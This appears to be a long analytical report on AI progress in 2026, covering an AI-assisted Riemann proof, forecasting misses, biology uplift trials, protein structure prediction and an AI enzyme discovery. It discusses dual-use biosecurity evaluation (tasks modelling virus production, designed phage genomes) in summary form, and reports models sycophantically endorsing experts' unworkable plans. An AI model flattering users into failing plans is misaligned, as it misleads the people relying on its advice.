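The six weeks run from 6 October to 16 November, starting with an OpenAI result, the first advance Alpöge lists. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) complains that Alpöge does not mention the computing power involved, which is essential for judging what individuals can do with AI.

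### Forecasts that were years too late

Few people expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. In December 2024, the mathematician Daniel Litt accepted an even-odds bet that nobody would prove it by the end of 2026, and he lost $200 six weeks before the deadline. In March 2025, he joked about a person who thought AI would prove it in 2026.

Forecasts made in 2026 were hardly better. In July, the forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was the 2040s, and a week before the announcement it was still 2035. Many Metaculus users rarely update their numbers, so they probably expected it somewhat sooner. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, suggested 2050 in October. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

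TechSpot quotes the number theorist James Maynard, who said in August that there was "no pathway" from Claude's approaches at the time to the hypothesis itself. He may have been right about those approaches, since work on the successful approach began only in October.

Some people had instead overestimated what such results would mean. In *Grant Sanderson*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel recalls asking Sanderson, who makes popular mathematics videos, in 2023 whether an AI that could win IMO gold would be able to do anything a person can. Sanderson answered that it would be one more benchmark, and he was right. After the Riemann proof, betting markets put the chance of someone settling P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 at over 50%, up from 5% a week earlier. thezvi considers that an overreaction.

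### How steady progress can produce a burst of proofs

A forecasting error of nine or more years does not mean that AI ability jumped by nine years' worth of progress. Forecasters could not extrapolate a trend to the Riemann hypothesis because nobody knew how difficult it would be for AI.

Benchmark scores rose well before AI solved a prominent open problem. The best FrontierMath score went from about 1% in mid-2024 to about 25% by autumn 2025, and Epoch AI's mathematics index began rising faster with the arrival of reasoning models. In 2026, famous results came in quick succession, but METR saw little change in how fast benchmark scores were growing.

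A steady rise in ability could produce this pattern. Suppose mathematicians have solved every problem up to a difficulty of 100, and have left 1,000 open problems spread evenly between 100 and 150. An AI's ability rises by 10 points on the same scale every six months. While it rises from 70 to 100, the AI solves no open problems, and its progress shows only in test scores. In the next six months it solves 200. Its ability is still growing at the same rate, but it has reached the open problems, which took mathematicians more than a century to accumulate.

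Real problems are less orderly. Some stay open because few people have tried them, which helps to explain why minor ones were solved first. Ordinary benchmarks also become less useful near this threshold. Somebody usually already knows the answers to their questions, so they may not measure much of an AI's progress beyond what people can do.

Spending rose far more abruptly than test scores. The Navier–Stokes proof used about 4,200 times as many output tokens as the August zeta result. Quanta Magazine reports an estimate that the Navier–Stokes computation cost several million dollars. At the same price per token, the August result would have cost a thousand dollars at most.

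Running many attempts helps a great deal when a computer can recognise a correct one. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 0.01% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1% with a hundred independent attempts and about 63% with 10,000. OpenAI's agents shared ideas, so their attempts were not independent, but the example shows how a larger budget can make an unlikely success likely. In this respect the proof resembles the historical jumps that happened because somebody was willing to pay for an extreme object.

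There may also have been a real jump in ability. OpenAI says it launched the effort partly because of a "step change in performance" in a model it had been training since 28 August. It gave no scores, so outsiders can't compare that change with the earlier trend. On the public evidence, a threshold effect and much greater spending explain most of the burst, and underlying progress was fast enough for AI to cross the threshold within a year.

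### Why mathematics moved so fast

Computers can check proofs completely. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, each step of a proof has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program called the kernel checks every step. It adds that programmers have written the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to be in the others.

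This let mathematicians confirm Alpöge's proof, which runs to 17 million lines of Lean and is too long for anyone to read. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT checked all 175,187 files and found that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. People still have to check that the Lean statement means what mathematicians intend. In this case, the statement matched the definition of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the day after its release.

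The same kind of checking supplies a reliable reward for reinforcement learning. Practice problems are also almost unlimited, since a program can change a number in a known theorem or drop one of its assumptions, and a model can then try to prove or disprove the result. Nobody needs to know the answer in advance, because Lean can check either proof.

Testing an idea in mathematics requires only computation. In August, Claude's agents tried about 650 approaches that failed before finding one that worked. Running 650 failed experiments in a laboratory might take years.

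### Patel's argument that other fields will follow

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues that mathematics is a preview of AI research, and that AI research will carry the other fields with it. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. AI is very good at well-defined problems that a computer can check, especially where persistence and knowledge of neighbouring fields help.
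2. Much of AI research consists of such problems. For example, researchers can measure how well a model predicts text it has not seen.
3. AI that matches the best human researchers could therefore arrive within a couple of years.
4. Better learning methods help in many fields at once. The transformer was invented for translation, and developers first refined reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming.
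5. By 2030, AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field.

The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence AI can ask powerful questions or open up new areas of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it less than mathematics does. AI companies mainly care whether a new method works, whereas mathematicians want to know why something is true.

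*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published in September, presents a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics. The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, but call solving them "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. For example, Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and the mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł says in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that the proof does not answer the question "why?" at all. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replies in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that groups of mathematicians can interpret such proofs together, as they have done with very long human ones. Either way, the number of famous problems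 solved is a poor measure of how fast understanding is growing.

Patel's second step is the most disputed. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), a reader, Cindy Wu, objects that most of the work in building general AI is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't game. Patel answers that good measures already exist, such as how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel also accepts that current AI is worse than people at almost everything, and says that GPT-6 can't edit videos even though it can solve Millennium problems.

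The economist Robin Hanson doubts the fourth step. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, published on Overcoming Bias, he argues that fast gains in mathematics and coding may stay mostly in those fields because their results are unusually easy to verify, and that AI has improved few other jobs. He suspects that intelligence depends more on many separate skills than on a few general tricks. If so, developers would have to work on each field in turn.

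Even in science, checking an idea can take a very long time. The introduction to Patel's *Terence Tao* gives the example of Copernicus, whose model of the planets moving in circles around the sun made less accurate predictions than Ptolemy's older Earth-centred model. A computer that rewarded only accurate predictions would have rejected Copernicus's model, even though it was the better idea.

Wang is more optimistic and says that a lack of intelligence no longer keeps AI from surpassing people in every field. Wang lists the remaining gaps as specialised know-how, practical infrastructure and experimentation. The 2026 proofs are weak evidence about how quickly AI can close the experimentation gap, because none of them required a physical experiment.

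## Laboratory biology: high test scores, little help at the bench

The best AI models now score well above human experts on written tests of laboratory biology. One widely used test, the Virology Capabilities Test from the non-profit SecureBio, has 322 difficult questions about troubleshooting experiments. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (May 2026) reports that about three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of the test. The latest models scored between 55% and 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists.

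The scoring makes the gap look wider than it is. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, explain that each question on such a test lists four to ten statements, and the test-taker has to pick out all the true ones. ("In silico" means on a computer.) If errors are independent, accuracies of 86% and 95% per statement would become scores of about 22% and 60% on a question with ten statements. The same rule applied to experts and models, so the models are still ahead on written knowledge of biology.

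Biology tests are also becoming less useful for comparing models. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study for RAND, found that many tasks no longer provide information and that recent gains came mostly on the difficult ones.

A model's test score does not show how much it helps people. Researchers measure that help as uplift, which is how much better people do a task with AI than with the internet alone. Zhang and colleagues, most of them from the data company Scale AI and from SecureBio, measured uplift with 57 novices on eight sets of biology tasks. Ten had no science background and took the written tests over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. The other 47 had science backgrounds and could program, and they typically did one long task each, with or without AI.

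The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time, up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. The written test results also depend on just ten people, a few of whom found some of the questions online.

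The models often did better alone than with a novice. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 28%, about half of what the latest models score by themselves. Some of that difference arises because the novices used older models, but Zhang and colleagues still conclude that the novices did not use the AI they had as well as they could have. If so, a model could improve a great deal on a test without its users improving as much.

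### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Participants in the Scale AI study did all their work on a computer. To test whether AI helps in a wet lab, the research non-profit Active Site ran a trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to AI and the internet, and the other 76 to have access to the internet alone.

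Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no teaching apart from safety training and a four-hour course on using AI, which both groups took. They had to work out how to do each task and which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the frontier models that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered at the time, with the usual safety filters switched off.

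The researchers registered their main measure before the trial began. They kept the judges from knowing which group had produced each sample. Two couriers, who took no part in the judging or analysis, collected both groups' samples and mixed them together.

Three of the five tasks were core tasks that together model the main steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a virus that cannot reproduce by itself. The other two were a warm-up in measuring tiny volumes of liquid and an exercise in measuring RNA. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rate on each task, and the table adds the number of people.

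| Task | With AI (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) |
| Cell culture (core) | 53 (68.8%) | 42 (55.3%) |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) |
| Virus production (core) | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) |
| RNA measurement | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) |
| All three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |

The main measure was completion of all three core tasks. The AI group did slightly worse on it, but the difference was far from statistically significant.

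Cell culture came closest to showing a clear benefit. The AI group did better, by a margin that would arise by chance about 6% of the time if AI made no difference. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap in success rates was wider, 79.7% against 62.5%, and would arise by chance only 2.5% of the time. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. But with several such comparisons, it was more likely that at least one would look convincing by luck.

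### What nine completions can show

Only nine people in the trial completed all three core tasks, so a difference of one or two people could have reversed the result. Two more completions in the AI group would have put it ahead, 7.8% to 6.6%. The measure also counts only people who succeeded at all three tasks. The AI group had more successes on cloning and virus production combined, 26 against 23, but fewer of its members completed all three.

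The trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for far higher success rates, 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. At the 6.6% rate they saw in the internet group, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, to about 17%.

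The study is much better evidence against a very large effect than against a small one. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Even at the upper end, only about 17% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks, assuming that 6.6% would do so without it.

The researchers also combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence.) They also estimated an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. If 18% of novices can do a task without AI, a 1.4-fold gain would raise that to about 25%. The researchers added this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it carries less weight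 than the measure they had registered in advance.

AI's help is clearest in partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI group for every step except the final step of cloning. These results are correlated, because anyone who completes a late step has usually completed the earlier ones. Taking that into account, the researchers estimate an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

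This resembles the hacking results, where models' scores were much closer together when partial success counted. Here, AI helped novices get a little further through a long process that most of them never finished.

### Forecasters expected much more

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results before anyone knew them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares those predictions with what happened.

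| Group | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The other 30 forecasters were biosecurity experts, whose predictions fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists.

The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual success rates, mainly because they overestimated novices. They expected AI to raise the success rate by about a third. Hong and colleagues' model gives almost the same estimate for the core tasks, a 1.32-fold gain, but with a wide interval (0.69 to 2.35). The superforecasters were close on how often novices would succeed with the internet alone, but they expected AI to double that rate.

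Forecasters expected AI to help more in the laboratory than it did. They had seen models beat experts on written tests and assumed that more of this skill would carry over to laboratory work. In mathematics they had made the opposite mistake, expecting AI to take years longer than it did.

The forecasters then became much more cautious. They predicted that if the trial were repeated with newer models, 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks in 2026 and 11% in 2030. They made these predictions before anyone had published an analysis of why the AI group failed.

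### The argument from tacit knowledge

A common explanation for the result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which a chatbot cannot pass on. The New York Times (2026) credits the term to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who liked to say that "we know more than we can tell". For example, an experimenter may need to decide whether to shake a tube on a machine or flick it by hand. Skilled people make thousands of such choices a day and often can't explain them, partly because they have forgotten the failures that taught them.

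Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that people learn these skills from hands-on mentors rather than by reading. The skills include muscle memory and a feel for how things should look, which written sources barely record. On this view, a model trained mainly on text can know every published method and still be a poor guide at the bench, and training it on more text would not help much.

Some of the trial's results fit this well. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, and the AI group rated it above any single model. A video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold an instrument. Between weeks two and eight, the AI group became less confident that the models were helping, while the other group became more confident that AI would have helped.

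People who used AI more heavily were not clearly more successful at cell culture either. This is weak evidence, because people who are struggling may ask more questions. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, and so never showed a model their work, but we can conclude little from this comparison about how useful images are.

Tacit knowledge explains the differences between tasks less well. Cell culture depends heavily on sterile technique and on judging cells by eye, so the researchers had expected novices to find it very hard, but more than half of the internet group succeeded, and the AI group did better still. AI gave no visible advantage in cloning, which includes a good deal of planning that people can do on a computer. If tacit knowledge were the main obstacle, we would expect roughly the reverse.

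The popularity of YouTube may also mean that laboratory know-how is not entirely tacit, since people can film some of it. The chatbots of 2025 could not easily use such videos to teach a beginner. A model that watched through a camera and demonstrated each movement might supply some of what was missing. The only remaining barrier would then be what people cannot learn from any demonstration.

### Wrong advice before the bench work began

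Transcripts of the participants' conversations with AI show a more ordinary problem. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) presents SecureBio and RAND's analysis of the cloning task. Before starting at the bench, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable way to join them. Both choices required only a computer, so AI should have been especially useful at this stage.

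According to the original paper, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials asked for the right ones. Only 12 people in the AI group succeeded, so a lack of practical skill seemed to explain nearly all the failures.

But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues found from the laboratory notebooks that 27 of the 60 people had used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Another four had the right pieces but an unsuitable method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

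Planning and bench work were similar obstacles. Of the 60 people, 31 had an unworkable plan, and 17 of the remaining 29 failed at the bench. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same 41% rate as those 29, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who planned well may also have been more careful at the bench.

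Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models often gave quick, plausible answers that were wrong. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a professor who has recorded oral histories of Cold War weapons programmes, points out that people who need a model's help will not know when its advice is bad. This could also explain why the same models scored so well on written tests. Experts write the test questions in precise technical terms, but a novice may leave out a crucial fact and then not notice that the answer makes no sense.

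Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make the mistakes the team had found, and are much less easily thrown off by badly written prompts. Torres also thinks that newer models invent plausible but wrong DNA sequences less often. If both are right, much of the barrier in 2025 was a weakness in the models that disappeared within about a year, without anyone having to record laboratory workers' unwritten skills. But correct advice does not guarantee a successful experiment, so someone would have to repeat the trial to find out how much the better advice helps.

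Such a repeat could well produce a threshold effect, because a participant with one wrong piece of DNA fails however good the rest of the plan is. A modest improvement in the models' reliability could therefore produce many more workable plans, even if novices became no more skilful. More than half of the novices might still fail at the bench.

SecureBio also disputes how much protection tacit knowledge provides. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), writing with other SecureBio scientists, note that the term can cover any practical know-how, from basic skills to rare expertise. They argue that the simplest forms of misuse require only the basic skills, so a beginner's inexperience is a poor safeguard. They base this judgement on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, not on an experiment. The trial partly supports it, since most of the AI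 group learned cell culture within eight weeks. But very few participants completed all the core tasks, even though they did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

### A small pilot and trials with experts

There is little public evidence from other wet-lab trials. Los Alamos National Laboratory tested a reasoning model with ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab. They had to get bacteria to produce proinsulin, from which the body makes insulin. Those with AI seemed to do somewhat better than those with only the internet, but the difference was not statistically significant. The laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) says it had been working with OpenAI to lay the groundwork for safeguards.

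A trial with ten people can detect only a very large effect. Suppose five people have AI and five do not, and four of those with AI succeed, compared with one of those without it. If AI makes no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would still occur by chance about one time in ten. The pilot is useful mainly as practice for larger trials.

Anthropic has tested people with PhDs in biology, who can judge a model's advice better than novices can. In its trials, they write plans for difficult virology work, and other experts grade the plans. In a 2025 trial, access to Claude Opus 4.5 roughly doubled the participants' scores. In 2026, experts with AI averaged 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.37 for those with only the internet. Hindustan Times reports that experts also worked much faster with AI, but that every plan contained critical errors that would have made it fail in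 practice.

Part of the problem was that the models were too agreeable. When an expert proposed an unworkable idea, the model often developed it enthusiastically instead of suggesting an alternative. One evaluator noted that Claude Mythos Preview had recommended steps that would guarantee failure. Even users with a doctorate may follow a confident suggestion outside their own speciality.

Because of the all-or-nothing effect, a rising score on such plans may make no practical difference for some time. If critical errors occur independently and average four per plan, only about 2% of plans will have none, compared with about 37% if the average falls to one. Anthropic's trials are therefore a better guide to approaching changes than a count of successful plans would be. However, they assess only written plans, not the bench work at which 17 of the 29 well-prepared novices failed.

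No public trial seems to have measured how much AI helps experts in a wet lab. This is a large gap, because experts already have the practical skills that novices lack and are more likely to notice a wrong answer. Luca Righetti, another senior author of the Active Site trial, writes in a post for METR that such trials are harder to run because experts are harder to recruit, success is harder to define when the research is new, and work on dangerous subjects needs stricter oversight.

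Evidence from everyday use is rough. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* reports a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders, in which 54% saw AI delivering value in regulatory documents, 21% in research analysis and only 1% in the wet lab. The four answers the article lists add up to 89%, so respondents may have chosen only the area where AI helped most. If so, those who chose another area may still find AI useful in the wet lab.

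### One measurement from mid-2025

The Active Site trial tested models that are now old. Its participants began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and had access to GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. At the recent rate on METR's chart, the time horizon for software tasks would have grown about sixteenfold between the start of the trial and December 2026. The help that models give at the bench has probably changed too, though there is no reason to think it grew at the same rate.

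Experience with software is also a reason not to read too much into one early trial. In METR's 2025 trial, AI slowed the programmers down even though models already did well on coding benchmarks, but within a year it was helping Anthropic's staff produce far more code. So test scores can run ahead of practical help outside biology too, and the gap can close fast. However, an AI can write and run a program by itself, while in an ordinary laboratory it still needs a person or a robot to do the physical work.

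Bench skill has no trend yet, which is the main difficulty in judging whether it jumps suddenly. Measuring a jump requires several earlier results on the same scale, and there is only one large trial. Active Site planned a follow-up for later in 2026. In November, Rodriguez and colleagues still described greater uplift as something future studies might find. Even two trials would give only a rough rate of progress, and a large gain between them could equally be a jump or a year of steady improvement.

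More frequent trials would help. Righetti proposes running them about every six months and using them to interpret the quicker written tests. He considers a shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. The first trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million he gives for LAB-Bench, a set of written biology questions, but it occupied a team of four for more than a year, and developers released four frontier models while it was under way. Until trials are more frequent, a model could give novices much better help in the laboratory for months before anyone measured the improvement.

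## Protein structure and DNA databases: what models learned from existing data

AI's ability to predict the shape of a protein has a much longer record than its ability to help with bench work, because a contest has tested such predictions every two years since 1994. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold 2 did so well that the contest's organisers considered the problem largely solved for single proteins. AlphaFold 2 learned from data that biologists had already published, which makes it the main counterexample to the claim that a lack of data prevents AI from acquiring biotech skills quickly.

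A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. Most chains fold by themselves into a particular three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does, such as which molecules an enzyme can act on. A gene specifies the order of the amino acids but doesn't directly reveal the shape. The protein-folding problem, as discussed here, is to predict the shape from the order.

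The biochemist Christian Anfinsen had shown by the early 1960s that a protein could return to its original shape after he unfolded it, so the order of its amino acids alone seemed to be enough to determine that shape. But a chain can bend in so many ways that trying them all would take longer than the age of the universe. Biologists therefore measured shapes with X-rays and later with electron microscopes, which could take months or years for one protein.

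### A blind contest and a very large gain

The contest is CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction). Its organisers collect proteins whose shapes a laboratory has measured but not yet published, so teams cannot look up the answers or choose the easy proteins. Each team receives only the order of the amino acids and submits predicted shapes, which independent assessors compare with the measurements.

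The main score is the global distance test, or GDT. A computer lays the predicted shape over the measured one and finds the percentage of amino acids that are within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of an atom.) The score is the average of the four percentages:

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

If a prediction places 50% of the amino acids within 1 ångström of their measured positions, 70% within 2, 85% within 4 and 95% within 8, its score is the average, 75. The organisers informally regard a score of about 90 as comparable to an experimental result. Because partly correct shapes earn credit, all-or-nothing marking can't explain a sudden rise in scores.

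The hardest targets are proteins with no known relative whose shape a team could copy. In DeepMind's chart, the best team's median score on these targets was about 40 or lower from 2006 to 2016, with no clear progress. The first version of AlphaFold raised it to nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 raised it to 87 in 2020. Across all targets, AlphaFold 2's median was 92.4.

The size of the 2020 jump depends on what counts as the earlier trend. The table uses rounded scores of 40, 60 and 87.

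| Period used for the earlier trend | Points a year | Time the 27-point gain would have taken | Years ahead in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 to 2016 | about 0 | no finite answer | no finite answer |
| 2006 to 2018 | 1.7 | 16 years | 14 |
| 2016 to 2018 | 10 | 2.7 years | less than 1 |

In the last row, 2018 is the start of a new trend. AI Impacts' rule requires two consecutive surprising results before a new trend starts. Under that rule, AlphaFold 2 is measured against the older trend and was well over ten years ahead, but the scores in that trend are too flat to give a reliable number. They also understate some progress, because the targets tended to get harder and each contest has at most a few dozen of the hardest kind.

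CASP also can't show whether the faster progress continued, because AlphaFold 2 left little room for improvement on single proteins. Other developers caught up quickly. Boltz-1, a free competitor to the 2024 model AlphaFold 3, came out six months after it with comparable abilities and took a quarter of the computing power to train, according to Teran in *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, a survey for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI).

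### Why the existing data were enough

AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 measured structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that biologists founded in 1971. Scripps News attributes AlphaFold 2's strength to this kind of narrow, specialised data, collected over decades. Each entry records, in a standard format, a protein's amino acid sequence and the shape the model had to learn to predict from it. The entries also covered the range of protein shapes well, because evolution reuses a limited number of basic folds.

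AlphaFold 2 also used sequences of proteins whose shapes were unknown. Suppose two amino acids are far apart on the chain but touch in the folded protein. If a mutation makes one larger, the protein may stop working unless the other becomes smaller. Over millions of years such paired changes accumulate, so two positions that tend to change together across related species are probably close together in space. AlphaFold 2 used these patterns to predict the protein's shape. DeepMind also had the system predict the shapes of about 350,000 more proteins, then trained it on its most confident predictions.

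The archive had grown steadily and was open to everyone, so the data did not change suddenly in 2018 or 2020. DeepMind contributed a better network design and a large, well-organised team. The computing power was modest even for 2020, equivalent to 100 to 200 graphics processors running for a few weeks. A forecaster who tracked only the archive's growth would have seen no sign of a jump. The data had built up for decades before anyone had a method that could use them fully, and much of the delayed progress then came within four years.

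The agreed target and fair test also helped. Researchers could tell within two years whether an idea worked, and DeepMind could measure its progress on a question biologists already cared about. Few other biological problems have all these advantages.

General-purpose models can now benefit from the same data without learning protein structure themselves, because they can run the specialised programs. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reported hit rates of over 20% across 15 target proteins when Claude designed binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target. In one set-up, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview each had 48 hours to run such programs, with up to 12,500 hours of processor time. A new language model therefore gains this skill as soon as it can operate the tools well.

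However, AlphaFold 2 solved only one problem. It mostly predicts a single stable shape, but many proteins move between several, and shape alone often doesn't reveal what a protein does inside a cell.

### Genomes for viruses that infect bacteria

DNA sequences are even more plentiful than protein structures, but they aren't labelled with what they do. Genome models learn from them much as language models learn from text, by predicting the next letter of DNA. The best known is Evo, from the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California.

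In 2025 Evo's developers used it to design complete genomes for a small virus that infects only bacteria. Teran reports that 16 of the 302 new versions they generated were viable. They were able to test 285, so about 6% of the tested designs worked. The model needed extra training, carefully chosen prompts and filters specific to this kind of virus. The developers had excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its original training data.

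A modest improvement in each gene's chance of working may greatly increase the 6% success rate. If all 11 of the virus's genes had to work and their failures were independent, a 77% chance per gene would give a success rate of about 6%, and a 90% chance would give 31%. Real genes interact, so this only illustrates how the overall rate can rise sharply when every gene must work.

Nobody can say how far ahead of trend the result was, because there was no earlier series of designed genomes to compare it with. Some of the experts Teran interviewed called genome models in general revolutionary, while others found them underwhelming. According to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), the spring update to Teran's survey, general DNA models did worse than specialised ones at predicting how active a gene will be and at identifying the mutations that change its activity. They also did poorly on cases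 very different from their training data. A model can evidently learn what a working genome tends to look like before it learns what each part does.

### An enzyme system found in 21 hours

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system in public DNA databases. Claude agents were looking for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA and that biologists use in many laboratory tools. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) states that the agents worked "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

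NDTV Profit's *Claude Uncovers CRISPR Like Previously Unknown Enzyme System Hidden in Bacteriophages* describes a search in which about 950 agents worked for 21 hours and identified more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases. They grouped these into 3,500 candidate systems and selected 20 for closer study. One agent found a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase in jumbo phages, which are large viruses that infect bacteria.

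The whole search used about 210 million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of what OpenAI's agents used for the Navier–Stokes proof. Anthropic estimates that an experienced scientist would need weeks or months for this kind of analysis.

Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* why earlier searches could have missed the pattern. Standard software sorts sequences by features researchers chose in advance, so it misses oddities that nobody thought to include. A person reading the sequences may notice an oddity, but can't read billions of sequences. Claude read the DNA directly and identified the repeats as unusual. The DNA databases double in size every four years, so the amount of unexamined data is growing fast.

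To test their idea, the agents then retrieved the results of a 2022 experiment that had recorded the RNA in bacteria infected by a jumbo phage. They found that the phage produced a lot of RNA from the repeats, which suggests that the repeats have a function but doesn't show what it is.

The new enzyme system is compared with CRISPR, the gene-editing technology, because of the repeats. Biologists first noticed CRISPR's repeated sequences in 1987. In 2005 several groups compared the DNA between the repeats with databases, found matches to viruses, and proposed that CRISPR was part of a bacterial defence. Experiments confirmed this in 2007, and the gene-editing tool followed in 2012. That process required both databases and experiments, and the new enzyme system is still at an early stage of it. In a CNN report on the Scripps News website, Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called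 the results very interesting but said that they didn't demonstrate gene editing.

### The dispute over who found it first

Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same systems for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, reports that he first found the enzymes in 2022. A company he had consulted for included them in a 2023 patent filing. His team hadn't published its main findings, but he had given Claude drafts of his dissertation and a paper.

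Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. It also said that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists couldn't access them. It regards the link between the enzyme, the repeats and a partner protein as Claude's main contribution. Mestre says his team had made that link more than a year earlier, partly from the same 2022 experiment. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the newspaper that many people in the field knew of these systems.

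Mestre doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking the work, and says he can't prove that the work influenced Claude. He told CNN he thought it more likely that people had guided the search to a greater extent than the announcement implied. The scientists gave the agents five example enzymes but haven't published their exact prompts. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, noted that four of the paper's six authors are senior experts in the field.

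On either account, someone found the system by searching databases that were already public, so the dispute affects who gets credit more than whether existing data contained the discovery. It remains uncertain how much of the speed came from AI alone. If the agents had no hints, 21 hours is impressive for work that specialists find slow. If people knew roughly where to look, the agents were more like a very fast assistant, which would still be useful to a laboratory with billions of sequences to check.

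### Why most biological data are harder to learn from

One reason to think protein structure is an exception is that it takes far fewer measurements to study than, for example, how cells respond to drugs. A folded protein has roughly one structure, so once one laboratory has measured it, others can use the result. A cell's response to a drug depends on the type of cell, the dose, the timing and which genes are active. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which form about 200 million pairs. Even in one type of cell under one set of conditions, testing the effect of switching off each pair would take over a thousand times as many experiments as there were structures in AlphaFold 2's training data.

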